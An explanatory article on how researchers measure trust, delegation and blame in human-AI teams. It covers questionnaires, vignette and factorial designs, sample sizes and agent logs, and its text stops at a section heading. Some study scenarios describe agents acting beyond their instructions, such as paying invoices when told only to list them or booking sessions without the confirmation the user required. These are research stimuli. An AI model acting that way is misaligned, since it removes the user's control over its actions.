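# Measuring trust, delegation and blame in human-AI teams: vignette studies and controlled experiments

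## What is measured: trust, delegation and blame

Researchers who study human-AI teams examine how far people trust an automated system they share work with, what they hand over to it, and whom they blame when it causes harm. The subject grew out of human factors engineering, the study of how people operate machines. Research on trust in automation began in earnest after personal computers spread in the 1980s, as Kohn, de Visser and colleagues recount in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021). Researchers have since applied its concepts and questionnaires to AI agents, programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out actions in other software. Developers add safety measures to these agents to prevent or limit harm, such as warnings or rules that block certain actions. Many of these measures work only through a person who reads, checks and decides, so their value depends on what that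 person does.

In a hypothetical case, an office agent reads a company's email, drafts replies and makes payments. As one safety measure, an approval prompt shows the user the details before the agent sends or pays anything, and the user clicks "allow" or "deny". The agent proposes to pay a $4,200 invoice from a regular supplier into a bank account that the company has never paid. The user clicks "allow". The invoice turns out to be a forgery, and the company loses the money.

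Researchers use separate terms for what the user thought of the agent, what she did, and who is at fault.

| Term | Meaning | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A person's expectation that an agent will do what they need in a situation where it might not | The user expects the proposed payment to be right |
| Reliance | Acting on an agent's output or letting its action stand | She clicks "allow" |
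| Delegation | Handing a task or decision to the agent before knowing the result | Last month she gave the agent access to the company's bank account |
| Trust calibration | How closely a person's trust matches how reliable the agent is | She expects 99 correct payments in 100, and the agent gets 90 right |
| Causal responsibility | A judgment of how far a party brought an outcome about, whether or not it was at fault | The forger wrote the invoice, the agent proposed the payment, her click released it |
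| Blame | A moral judgment that a party is at fault for a harm | Her manager thinks she should have checked the account number |

### How the concepts come apart

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter, because a user who could verify every payment at a glance, or who would lose nothing from a wrong one, would not need to trust the agent.

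Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so either can occur without the other. An operator may trust the automation but not switch it on, because time is short or setting it up takes more effort than it saves. The office user may distrust the agent but approve everything, because forty prompts arrive before lunch and each proper check takes five minutes. A log of her clicks would look the same as that of a colleague who trusts the agent completely. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* raises this problem with studies that infer trust from behaviour, because the same yes-or-no decision can come from high trust in one person and low trust in another.

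The evidence on how often attitude and behaviour diverge is mixed. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* describes a generally positive correlation whose strength varies widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study with a strong relationship and others with large gaps. In one of the latter, people answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help, and their stated trust differed substantially from their use of it. Lee and See report an older, unexpected finding that people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected more of its failures than low scorers did (53.4% against 18.7%) when the automation's reliability stayed constant. A more trusting attitude, as measured by that scale, was therefore not associated with poorer monitoring.

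Delegation and reliance happen at different times. The user delegates when she connects the agent to the bank account, and she relies on it each time she lets a proposed payment through. The literature often blurs this distinction. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* lists delegation with compliance and agreement rate as signs of one underlying trust, and Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, treat following an AI recommendation as a form of delegation. The distinction matters for safety measures because a prompt could move delegation and reliance in different directions. A user who knows a prompt will appear might hand over payments she would otherwise have made herself, and then skim the prompts.

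Blame differs from trust more than any of these do. Trust is the user's own attitude toward what the agent will do, while blame is a judgment about what has already happened, often made by someone else. If the agent had made 500 correct payments before the forged invoice, the user's trust would have been reasonable, but her manager might still blame her. Blame can also differ from causal responsibility. An auditor might agree that the user's click released the money but not blame her, because the forgery would have fooled anyone. The auditor might instead blame the developer, who took no action that morning, for designing a prompt that hid the account number.

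### Why more trust is not the aim

Developers who want people to use their product have an interest in raising trust, but research on automation has long treated too much trust as just as much a failure as too little. The field takes its terms for these failures from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring it properly or to make biased decisions, and disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

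Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who ignore how rare the event they want to detect is. Suppose 10 of the office agent's 1,000 payments are wrong, and a warning appears on 9 of those 10 but also on 5% of the 990 correct ones. The user then sees about 59 warnings, of which about 50 are false. She will learn to click past them, so the warning will protect very little even though it catches 90% of errors. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave people the remaining work without regard for how well people can do it. An approval prompt that asks one person to vet hundreds of payments a day may be an example.

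The aim is for trust to match capability, which Lee and See call calibration. In overtrust, a person's trust exceeds what the system can do, and in distrust it falls short. Lee and See also describe two properties that can't be seen in a single average. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A user who feels about the same toward an agent that gets 80% of payments right and one that gets 99% right has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments. For example, the office user might sensibly trust the agent to draft replies but not to pay first-time payees.

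An experiment at Google DeepMind shows why specificity matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI model and paid human raters judge the factual accuracy of 1,918 AI-generated sentences. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, while individual raters averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the majority vote of the human raters reached 71.3%. Raters who simply trusted this AI more would have become more accurate overall but less accurate on those 280 sentences, where human judgment could have helped.

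Calibration has limits as a target. Benk and Sokol point out that it presupposes a known correct answer. An invoice is either genuine or not, but there may be no correct answer about whether a drafted reply to an angry client strikes the right tone, and then no one can say how much trust the draft deserved. They also observe that researchers measure calibration in largely the same way as appropriate reliance, by varying how good the AI is and counting how often people follow it. This is convenient, but it measures only what people do, not their attitude towards the AI.

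### Asking people about trust

Most researchers use questionnaires to measure trust as an attitude. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier review which found that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI used them.

The most popular questionnaire predates modern AI. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues presented it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), and a journal version followed in 2000. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English sorted 138 candidate words and supplied new ones. Another 120 people rated how closely each of 96 words related to trust or to distrust, and 30 more compared 30 of the words in pairs. The team used the resulting clusters of words to write twelve statements, which respondents rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five are negative, such as "The system is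 deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven are positive, such as "The system is reliable" and "I am confident in the system". The positive statement "I am familiar with the system" fits poorly with the rest, because a user who has watched the office agent make mistakes on invoices for a year could be very familiar with it without trusting it.

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites and can be measured with one score, mainly because words' ratings for trust and for distrust in automated systems had a correlation of −0.95. This correlation across words shows that people associate "honesty" with trust and "betray" with distrust, but it doesn't show whether someone who trusts a particular system can also be wary of it. Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 participants, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and filled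 in Jian and colleagues' questionnaire. A single dimension fitted the answers poorly, while two dimensions, trust and distrust, fitted acceptably.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) also found two factors but cautioned that the split may be an artefact of the negative wording, so the theoretical question remains open. In practice, ignoring the split can hide differences between users. To get one score, researchers flip the negative items (a 6 becomes a 2) and average everything. A user who gives the office agent 6 for "reliable" and 6 for "I am wary" gets an average of 4 on those two items. So does a user who answers 4 to both because she has no opinion. The first user might well check every new payee, but researchers cannot distinguish the two users from the single score.

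The scale has other known faults. The expert-reviewed HRI Scale Database entry *Trust in Automation* (2025) calls the original statistical analysis non-standard. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the scale skews answers toward the positive end. A mean of 5 out of 7 is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system, although a difference between two groups who filled in the same form can still be informative. Many researchers also reword the items, replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and rarely check whether the reworded scale still measures the same thing.

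Moritz Körber's later, longer questionnaire has 19 items and includes topics the older one omits. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists statements such as "The system state was always clear to me" and "The developers are trustworthy". The last item is useful for studying AI agents because a user may think well of the company but poorly of its product.

Long forms interrupt the work, so researchers who want to follow trust over time need short ones. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reduces the twelve items to three:

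- "I am confident in the AI assistant"
- "The AI assistant is reliable"
- "I can trust the AI assistant"

A user could answer the three-item short form after every tenth payment. It picked up differences in the described system's performance and integrity much as the full form did. All three items come from the positive half of the full form, so none measures wariness directly. The shortest measure is a single item, typically "I trust the agent" with a rating scale. It takes seconds to answer, but researchers cannot check whether respondents answer consistently across related items, and different respondents may be thinking of competence, honesty, or a willingness to let the agent act.

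All these forms share some gaps. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* notes that ratings given after a task can miss rapid changes during it and are influenced by the outcome. The office user's trust score from the day after the forged invoice is therefore weak evidence of her trust when she clicked. Trust items also don't measure fault, so blame and causal responsibility need their own questions, asked separately about the user, the agent and the developer.

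### How the experiments work

The validation study in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* illustrates the standard method. In its first experiment, each of 270 participants read a vignette, a short description of a situation, about a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan, or a medical diagnosis app. The system performed well in one version and badly in the other. Each participant's vignette was chosen at random. This random assignment allows a causal conclusion because, with enough people, the groups differ on average only in what they read. A difference in their ratings therefore comes from the text and not from, say, one group having more technology enthusiasts.

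Each person read only one version, so the design was between-participant. In a within-participant design, each person sees every version. The office user, for example, might work one week with the approval prompt and one week without it, in random order. This design needs fewer people because each person is compared with herself, but the first week can affect the second. If she has the prompt first, she may keep checking account numbers out of habit after it is removed.

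A manipulation check is a question that tests whether participants noticed and understood what the researchers varied. If users trust an agent with a warning no more than one without it, the warning may have had no effect, or nobody may have read it. Without a check, researchers can't tell which explanation is right. The vignette study checked this in advance with a pilot, which confirmed that readers saw a risk in the situations and perceived the intended differences between the systems.

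Researchers usually report the size of a difference as d, the gap between two group means divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores):

d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / standard deviation

If trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a warning lowers the mean by 0.75, d is 0.5. A common rule of thumb calls 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The vignette study found a d of 1.6 for the car and 1.9 for each of the other two systems. With bell-shaped scores, a d of 1.6 puts the average reader of the favourable text above roughly 95% of those who read the unfavourable one. But the texts differed starkly, so these results show that the questionnaire can distinguish a good system from a bad one, not whether it could detect an office agent slipping from 99% to 95% correct. The trust scores also predicted people's stated intention to use the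 system, but the researchers call for tests against actual behaviour.

Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data. It matters in trust research because researchers can report one trust score or separate scores for trust and distrust, with or without the familiarity item. Without preregistration, they could try each option and report only the one that showed an effect. Scharowski and colleagues preregistered their experiment.

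Researchers disagree about what an experiment on a safety measure should record. Some ask people to read about an incident, such as one involving a forged invoice, and rate how far they would trust the agent and whom they blame. Others prefer to observe what users delegate and what they click when they have something to lose. A third group objects that recording a choice doesn't show whether it was a good one, and scores it against the choice that would have served the user best given what she could know when the prompt appeared.

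## The case for vignettes, and how to design one

Comparing companies that use an approval prompt with companies that don't would not clearly show whether the prompt changes whom people blame. Companies that use it may also be more cautious, give their agents larger payments to make, or employ people who check more. In a vignette study, the researcher writes the incident, so she can add or remove the prompt without changing the rest of the story. Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig, in *Complexity, Learning Effects and Plausibility of Vignettes in the Factorial Survey Design*, write that the method can identify the effect of single factors that are often mixed together in reality.

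Vignettes can also present harms that researchers are not allowed to cause. Aguinis and Bradley (2014), in *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies*, cite a study in which employees of a law enforcement agency read about workplace romances that led to accusations of sexual harassment. No ethics committee would let researchers arrange such a romance, or take $4,200 from a company to see whom the manager blames. Experiments with real stakes usually put only a bonus of a few dollars at risk.

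A vignette can also describe things that don't exist yet. Suppose the office agent's developer is considering showing the supplier's usual account number next to the new one. The developer can describe that feature in one sentence, even if building it might take weeks. They can compare three versions of the prompt in vignettes and build the one that looks best.

Vignettes also suit the study of blame because the people who judge an incident have often not seen it. A manager, an insurer or a juror learns about the forged invoice from a written account, which is roughly what a vignette participant gets. Vignettes suit trust less well, because users form it by working with the agent, and a participant who reads two paragraphs has to imagine that experience. Aguinis and Bradley accept that hypothetical scenarios reproduce some pressures badly, such as those of high-stakes business decisions like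 mergers. Researchers still have to test whether answers about described agents predict behaviour with real ones, because good design alone cannot establish this.

### One story, several details, or a choice

In the simplest design, researchers write two versions of a story that differ in one detail, and each participant reads one version. The validation study of the trust questionnaire used this design, with systems that performed well or badly. Such a study is easy to run and explain, but it tests the effect of only one detail. An approval prompt might matter a great deal when the money is gone for good and hardly at all when the bank can return it, and a study with only one ending would not show this difference.

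A factorial design varies several details independently and uses every combination of them. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) uses eight versions of one driving scenario. A driver reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with right of way. The car's AI assistant is active or inactive, it communicates by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and the cars either crash or don't (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). The assistant is in the car in all eight versions. Otherwise, only the versions with an active assistant would mention AI, and the mention alone might change the ratings.

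The number of vignettes in a factorial design grows quickly as factors are added. In Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016), *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*, Austrians judged what income would be fair for fictional employees. The employees varied in gender (two levels) and in education, experience, industry and parental leave (three levels each), which makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 possible descriptions. That is too many for one person to read carefully, so each respondent judged nine.

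In a conjoint design, participants rank or choose between descriptions that differ in several details at once, and researchers infer how much weight participants give each detail. Aguinis and Bradley recommend it for judgments that people don't make openly or with full awareness. For example, an office manager might say that safety matters most to her but always pick the faster agent.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) used paired choices of this sort with 30 participants. In one pair, the user has asked an agent to book a language review session with notes, and wants to confirm each booking first. One agent gets the notes right but books without asking. The other asks first but leaves out one translation. When the user had required approval, participants chose the agent that followed the user's wishes but left the work incomplete in 68.3% of such comparisons.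 When the user had told the agent to go ahead alone, they chose the agent that obeyed but left the work incomplete in only 15.0%. Rating each agent separately would have shown less directly what people would give up to be asked first.

The office study below uses a factorial design with ratings because it has to measure blame for several parties at once. A developer who only wants to know which of two prompts customers prefer could use a conjoint design and ask fewer questions.

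### Writing the office study

The study varies three details of the forged-invoice incident.

| Detail | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Control | "The agent paid the invoice without asking Dana." | "The agent showed Dana the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, and asked whether to pay. Dana clicked 'allow', and the agent paid the invoice." |
| Reversibility | "The bank says that it can reverse the payment." | "The bank says that it cannot reverse the payment." |
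| Instruction | "Make a list of the supplier invoices that are due this week." | "Take care of the supplier invoices that are due this week." |

The instruction determines whether the payment is overreach, an action that goes beyond the task the agent was given. Paying the invoices is overreach if Dana told the agent to make a list, but it could be a reasonable reading of her instruction if she told the agent to take care of them.

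Two of the eight vignettes follow in full. They differ only in control. In both, the instruction is open and the bank cannot reverse the payment.

**Acts alone**

> Dana keeps the accounts of a furniture company with 20 employees. The company uses an AI agent that can read its email and make payments from its bank account. On Monday Dana wrote to the agent: "Take care of the supplier invoices that are due this week." One of them, for $4,200, appeared to come from the company's regular timber supplier. It listed a bank account that the company had never paid before. The agent paid the invoice without asking Dana. On Thursday the supplier called to ask where its money was. The invoice was a forgery, and the $4,200 had gone to the forger. The bank says it cannot reverse the payment.

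**Asks first**

> Dana keeps the accounts for a furniture company with 20 employees. The company uses an AI agent that can read company email and make payments from the company's bank account. On Monday Dana wrote to the agent: "Take care of the supplier invoices due this week." One invoice, for $4,200, appeared to come from the company's regular timber supplier. It listed a bank account that the company had never paid before. The agent showed Dana the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, and asked whether to pay. Dana clicked "allow", and the agent paid the invoice. On Thursday the supplier called to ask where its money was. The invoice was a forgery, and the $4,200 had gone to the forger. The bank says it cannot reverse the payment.

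Details that researchers don't mean to study can still distort the results. Steiner and colleagues gave each of their nine occupations its own surname and noticed only after the study that this tied every name to one job. They think the effect was negligible, since the names had no connection with the jobs. In the office study, calling the supplier "Hartley Timber" in one version and "QuickPay Holdings" in another would be a more serious mistake, because readers would expect Dana to be suspicious of the second. Keeping the name constant or leaving it out is safest.

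All eight combinations also have to make sense. If the agent given the narrow instruction had lacked access to the bank account, it could not have made the payment. Aguinis and Bradley advise researchers to replace such combinations and to ask people like the intended participants which details are realistic. For this study, that means asking people who handle invoices.

The next decision is how many of the eight vignettes each participant reads. Aguinis and Bradley discourage designs in which each person reads only one, because she has nothing to compare it with, and one person's 60 out of 100 for blame may be another's 40. If each participant reads four, the researchers need a rule for assigning them. Atzmüller and Steiner (2010), in *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research*, compare two such rules. One is random selection, which mixes the effects of different details by chance,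 so its results depend heavily on the assumption that the details don't interact. For example, a participant might draw the two vignettes in which the agent acts alone with the open instruction and the two in which it asks first with the narrow one. The researchers could not then use her ratings to separate the effect of control from that of the instruction.

With a systematic selection, the researchers choose which effects to mix. They could mark the versions "acts alone", "cannot reverse" and "open instruction", then put the four vignettes with zero or two marked versions in one set and the other four in a second set. Every version of every detail then appears twice in each set. Across both sets, the three-way interaction is the only effect the researchers can't separate from the difference between the sets. Few developers will need that interaction, which would show, for example, whether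 the prompt's influence on the effect of reversibility depends on the instruction.

A participant who reads one incident with a prompt and another without it can guess that the study is about prompts, and may then give the answer that sounds most sensible. Steiner and colleagues had the same worry about gender and pay, so each of their respondents saw only men or only women. The office study can do the same. Each participant reads only vignettes in which the agent acts alone or only vignettes in which it asks, and sees all four combinations of the other two details. The drawback is that the two groups may use the scale differently by chance. Steiner and colleagues reduced that problem with an anchor, by having respondents first fill in a blank vignette with their own job details and a fair income for that job, then judge the other employees against it. In the office study, everyone could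 first rate the same incident, in which a human bookkeeper pays a forged invoice.

### When the vignette changes the user as well

The two sample vignettes are meant to vary a safety measure, but they also vary the user's conduct. In the first, Dana only gives an instruction. In the second, she also sees the unfamiliar account number and approves the payment. If participants blame her more in the second, they may be reacting to the prompt or to her carelessness. If they blame the agent less, they may be giving it credit for asking, or they may have found somebody else to blame.

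Researchers can narrow the gap by giving Dana the same knowledge in both versions. The "acts alone" vignette would gain a sentence: "Dana had read the invoice that morning, including the account number, and had seen nothing wrong with it." She would then have looked at the same information and made the same mistake in both versions. They would still differ in whether she clicks to approve, and no rewriting can remove that difference because an approval prompt asks for a click.

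A third version can separate the effect of clicking "allow" from the effect of having a chance to intervene. The agent sends Dana a notice with the payment details and waits ten minutes before paying. She reads the notice and does nothing. If participants blame her as much as when she clicked "allow", they blame her because she could have stopped the payment. If they blame her less, the act of approving adds to the blame.

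The researchers could also vary how carefully Dana checks. In one version she compares the account number with last month's invoice and finds a letter, also forged, that announces the change of bank. In another she clicks "allow" two seconds after the prompt appears. A prompt might shift blame to Dana only when she is careless, and a study that didn't specify how carefully she checked couldn't detect that difference.

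The same problem affects other safety measures. Suppose the developer adds a warning that appears whenever the agent is about to pay a new account. If a vignette mentions the warning, the researcher also has to specify what happened with it.

| The warning was... | Sentence in the vignette | Does the company lose money? |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | "The agent has no warning for new accounts." | Yes |
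| Effective | "A warning appeared. Dana called the supplier and stopped the payment." | No |
| Faulty | "The agent has a warning for new accounts, but it did not appear." | Yes |
| Ignored | "A warning appeared. Dana closed it and let the payment go through." | Yes |
| Switched off | "Dana had switched the warning off last month because it appeared too often." | Yes |

Comparing the absent warning with the faulty one keeps Dana's conduct the same, although participants may blame the developer for the malfunction itself. Comparing the faulty warning with the ignored one mostly tests how people judge Dana. When someone has switched the warning off, it matters who did it and why. Participants may blame a manager who wanted faster payments more than they blame Dana, and they may blame the developer more if the warning had been wrong fifty times a week.

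The story with an effective warning differs from the story with no warning in both the warning and the outcome, since only the second ends in a loss. To separate these effects, the researchers should add a story without a warning in which Dana happens to notice the account number and stops the payment. Longin and colleagues did something similar when they wrote versions with and without a crash for both the active and the inactive assistant.

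A study that includes only losses is biased because it leaves out the cases where the warning works. Suppose the warning stops 90 of every 100 forged invoices, and trust in the agent averages 70 out of 100 when the warning works and 30 when it doesn't. Average trust across all forged invoices is then 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66, but a study of losses alone would report 30. Researchers can use vignettes to estimate the 70 and the 30, but they need records of how the warning performs to get the 90%.

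### What to ask after the story

Researchers can measure blame for several parties in two ways. Participants can rate each party separately from 0 ("not at all to blame") to 100 ("completely to blame"), or divide 100 points among the parties. The two methods can produce different answers to the same question. Suppose the average ratings are as follows.

| Party | Rating, acts alone | Rating, asks first | Share, acts alone | Share, asks first |
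|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 30 | 60 | 21% | 35% |
| The agent | 50 | 50 | 36% | 29% |
| The developer | 60 | 60 | 43% | 35% |

In the separate ratings, the prompt doubled the blame on Dana and didn't change the blame on the agent or the developer. In the shares, it appears to have reduced the blame on those two, because shares have to total 100 and a rise for one party forces a fall for another. Shares suit questions about a fixed amount, such as who should cover the $4,200. Separate ratings are better for most questions about safety measures, because a prompt might raise blame for everyone and researchers would want to see that.

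Shares also depend on who is on the list. If the forger is included, he might get 70 points, leaving little for the other three. If he is left out, all the points have to be divided among them. Separate ratings are less sensitive to this, though a reader who has just given the forger 100 may still blame everyone else less.

The wording of a scale also affects what it measures. Longin and colleagues showed participants statements such as "The sensory AI-assistant deserves blame for the accident", with a slider from −100 ("completely disagree") to 100 ("completely agree"). This measures how strongly participants agree, which is not quite the same as how much blame they assign. Someone who is certain that the assistant deserves a little blame could reasonably move the slider to 100.

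To separate blame from causal responsibility, the office study could ask "How much is Dana at fault for the loss?" and then "To what extent did Dana's actions cause the loss?", and repeat both questions for the agent, the developer and the forger. Longin and colleagues also asked separately about responsibility, blame or praise, causality, and whether each party could have acted differently.

The developer will also want to know what people would do next. It is better to ask about a specific task than to ask "Would you use this agent again?", because someone might let the agent draft emails but not use the bank account. For example, the developer could ask, "If you kept this company's accounts, how would you want the agent to handle the next supplier invoice?" and offer three answers: pay without asking, ask before paying, or make no payments at all. Oh and colleagues asked this kind of question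 after each incident and told participants to answer for themselves rather than for the user in the story.

Two kinds of manipulation check are useful. A factual check, such as "Did the agent ask Dana before it paid?", tests whether participants noticed a detail. The other kind tests whether the detail changed the perception it was meant to change, for example "How much control did Dana have over this payment?" Participants can answer the factual check correctly even when the detail hasn't changed their perception.

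*Working With AI* (Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues, 2026) shows the consequences of that second failure. Participants read about a day's work with an AI system presented as either a tool or a teammate, then rated the system from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate). The average ratings were 27.67 for the tool vignette and 30.60 for the teammate vignette, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .416). Both groups, on average, saw the AI as closer to a tool. The researchers then turned to correlations between how participants saw the AI and how close they felt to it. These can be informative, but without random assignment they don't establish that one caused the other. People who like AI may both see it as a teammate and feel close to it.

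Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that their vignettes differed too little to overcome what people already believed about AI. The difference should be easier to notice in the office study, where one agent asks before paying and the other pays without asking, but a pilot with a few dozen people would still be a worthwhile check. Researchers should also be wary of dropping everyone who fails a check, because this can undo the benefit of random assignment. If the longer "asks first" vignette loses more careless readers than the shorter one, the two groups no longer match. Reporting the results with and without those participants shows whether excluding them changes the findings.

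The last design choice is the order of the questions. Questions about trust and delegation should come first, because a participant who has just rated how much the agent is to blame may give it a lower trust rating to stay consistent. The blame and cause questions can follow, with the parties listed in random order. The factual checks should come at the end, because participants can work out what the study is about from a question like "Did the agent ask first?"

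### How many people

Studies of this kind are often too small. Suppose, for example, that when the agent acts alone, participants blame the developer more if the bank cannot reverse the payment, and that the true difference is d = 0.35, or about a third of a standard deviation in the ratings. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), using a two-sided test with the usual 5% false-positive rate.

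The test counts a difference as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical amount by which a result varies from sample to sample. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. With n people per cell (the group that reads one version), the standard error of a difference between two averages, in units of d, is √(2/n). Setting 0.35 = 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

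n = 2 × 2.80² / 0.35² = 15.68 / 0.1225 = 128

A small correction brings this to about 130 per cell, or 260 people.

A developer is more likely to ask whether the approval prompt removes the effect. That takes four cells: acts alone or asks first, with a payment that the bank can or cannot reverse. The quantity of interest is now a difference between two differences, 0.35 without the prompt and 0 with it. Four averages contribute their errors instead of two, so the standard error is √(4/n):

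n = 4 × 2.80² / 0.35² = 31.36 / 0.1225 = 256

That is about 260 per cell, or 1,040 people. If the prompt only halves the effect, the difference between the differences shrinks to 0.175:

n = 4 × 2.80² / 0.175² = 31.36 / 0.0306 = 1,024

The study now needs about 1,030 per cell, or 4,120 people. Halving the difference quadruples the sample, because n depends on its square.

Some researchers avoid this expense by testing the effect separately with and without the prompt. If it is significant only without the prompt, they mistakenly conclude that the prompt removed it. If the prompt actually halves the effect and each cell has 130 people, the test in the "asks first" half would miss the remaining effect about seven times in ten. In each of those studies, the researchers could wrongly report that the prompt had eliminated the effect.

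Asking each participant for more than one rating greatly reduces the sample needed. In the design above, each person rates both reversible and irreversible losses, so the researchers can use the difference between that person's two ratings. If the two ratings correlate at 0.5, detecting that the prompt removes the effect completely takes about 260 people (130 in each prompt group) instead of 1,040. Detecting that the prompt halves the effect takes about 1,030 instead of 4,120.

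Researchers have to recruit extra people to make up for those they will exclude. Longin and colleagues recruited 440 people for each stage of their main study and kept 388 and 358, losses of 12% and 19%. With about 93 people per cell, they could detect a difference of about d = 0.41 between two cells, but a difference between two such differences would have to be about d = 0.58 to be detectable. Hoffmann and colleagues started with 484 unpaid volunteers and kept 217. A study that needs 1,040 usable participants and expects to lose 15% should recruit about 1,220.

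### Why one incident is not enough

Even with 4,000 participants, the office study would test only one case, a forged invoice. Readers might blame Dana for approving the payment because most people know that invoice fraud exists. They might judge her differently if the agent had asked to delete a folder whose contents she couldn't see. A large sample makes the invoice result more precise but doesn't show how readers would judge the folder case. Steiner and colleagues note that what a well-controlled vignette study finds doesn't automatically extend to other factors, settings or questions. Longin and colleagues, who used a single driving scenario, call for replications in other domains such as healthcare.

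The psychologist William McGuire put the worry more harshly in 1973, complaining that experiments can end up testing "whether the experimenter is a sufficiently ingenious stage manager" (quoted in Aguinis and Bradley). For example, a researcher who believes that prompts shift blame to users will easily think of an incident where they do.

The remedy is to write several incidents and treat them as a sample. For the office agent, these might include a contract sent to the wrong client, a deleted folder, a cancelled booking and a price list published too early. Each has the same versions as the invoice incident. Drawing them from a list of real incidents is better than inventing them, because invented incidents tend to resemble each other and fit the researcher's theory.

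The analysis has to treat them as a sample too. If the researchers simply average over the incidents, their statistics describe how the result would vary with new participants but the same stories. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) showed that this can produce far too many false positives when the real claim is about stories in general. They recommended mixed-effects models, which estimate the average effect while allowing people and stories to vary around it. For the approval prompt, a simple version is:

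rating = b₀ + b₁ × prompt + person + story + (story × prompt) + error

Here "prompt" is 1 if the agent asks first and 0 if it doesn't, and b₁ is the prompt's average effect. The "person" term allows for participants who blame everybody, and the "story" term for incidents that make everyone angry. The term in brackets lets the prompt have a larger effect in some stories than in others.

That bracketed term determines how many stories the study needs. Suppose the prompt's average effect is 0.35, and the effect varies between stories with a standard deviation of 0.2. With one story, this variation contributes a standard error of 0.2 to any claim about agents in general, however many people take part. The average effect would then be at most 1.75 standard errors from zero, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. With eight stories, the contribution falls to 0.2/√8 = 0.07.

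A study with more stories still needs many people. With eight stories and one rating per person, the total standard error for n people in each prompt group is √(2/n + 0.2²/8). To reach 80% power it has to be 0.125 (0.35/2.80), which takes about 190 people per group rather than 130. The extra 60 are needed to support a claim about incidents of this kind rather than about one invoice. These figures are slightly optimistic, because eight stories are too few to estimate precisely how much stories vary.

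### Agent logs as vignettes

A paragraph about Dana compresses several days into a few sentences. Someone who works with an agent sees a sequence of messages and actions, and her trust may change along the way. Agent logs can reproduce that sequence cheaply. Aguinis and Bradley recommend video and other immersive formats for realism but note that they cost more; one study they cite had to hire five actors. Much of what a real user of an office agent sees is text anyway.

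Oh and colleagues built their vignettes this way, adapting most of them from Proactivity-Gym, their simulated test environment for agents that offer help without being asked. The 30 participants, all students or professionals familiar with AI models, each read four logs of a simulated week and rated their trust from 1 to 5 at days 2, 4 and 7. Before each rating they reviewed everything that had happened so far.

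In one log, the user takes an evening language class and has connected an agent to her calendar. On day 1 she tells it to always get her confirmation before adding a review session or a reminder. On day 2 the agent proposes a session, waits for her approval and adds it. On day 3 she repeats the request. On day 4 the agent adds a session and a reminder without asking, then reports what it did. The slot is free, and nothing goes wrong.

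The strength of the design is that the agent's work was correct throughout all four logs, so a loss of trust can't be a reaction to a bad outcome. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent that had followed the user's wishes departed from them, and rose by an average of 1.27 when it returned to them. In logs where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, average trust ended at 3.43, one point below its first value of 4.43, although participants rated the final action as appropriate (4.71 out of 5). A single vignette about the last day would have shown participants a well-behaved agent without the history that made them wary of it.

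Participants also seem to have judged from the described user's point of view. In separate comparisons between two agents whose work was equally good, they chose the agent that followed the user's wishes 85.7% of the time when they shared those wishes and 90.6% of the time when they didn't.

Some features of the study limit what we can conclude from the trust figures. The participants were a small and unusual group of thirty people who know AI well, and they read about a week of events in minutes. In the language-class log, the user repeats her request the day before the agent disregards it, which makes the breach look more blatant than a lapse after months of routine work would. The page for day 4 also reminded participants of their earlier rating ("4/5"), which may have pulled the new rating toward the old one or encouraged them to register a change. A study of the office agent could test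 this by showing the earlier rating to a random half of participants.

Logs can also show how carefully the user checks, so the vignette doesn't have to state it. For example, the researchers can show Dana approving thirty genuine invoices, some after phoning the supplier and some within two seconds, before the forged one arrives. Participants can then judge for themselves how careful she was, and the researchers can vary her record independently of the prompt.

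## The case for observing what people delegate

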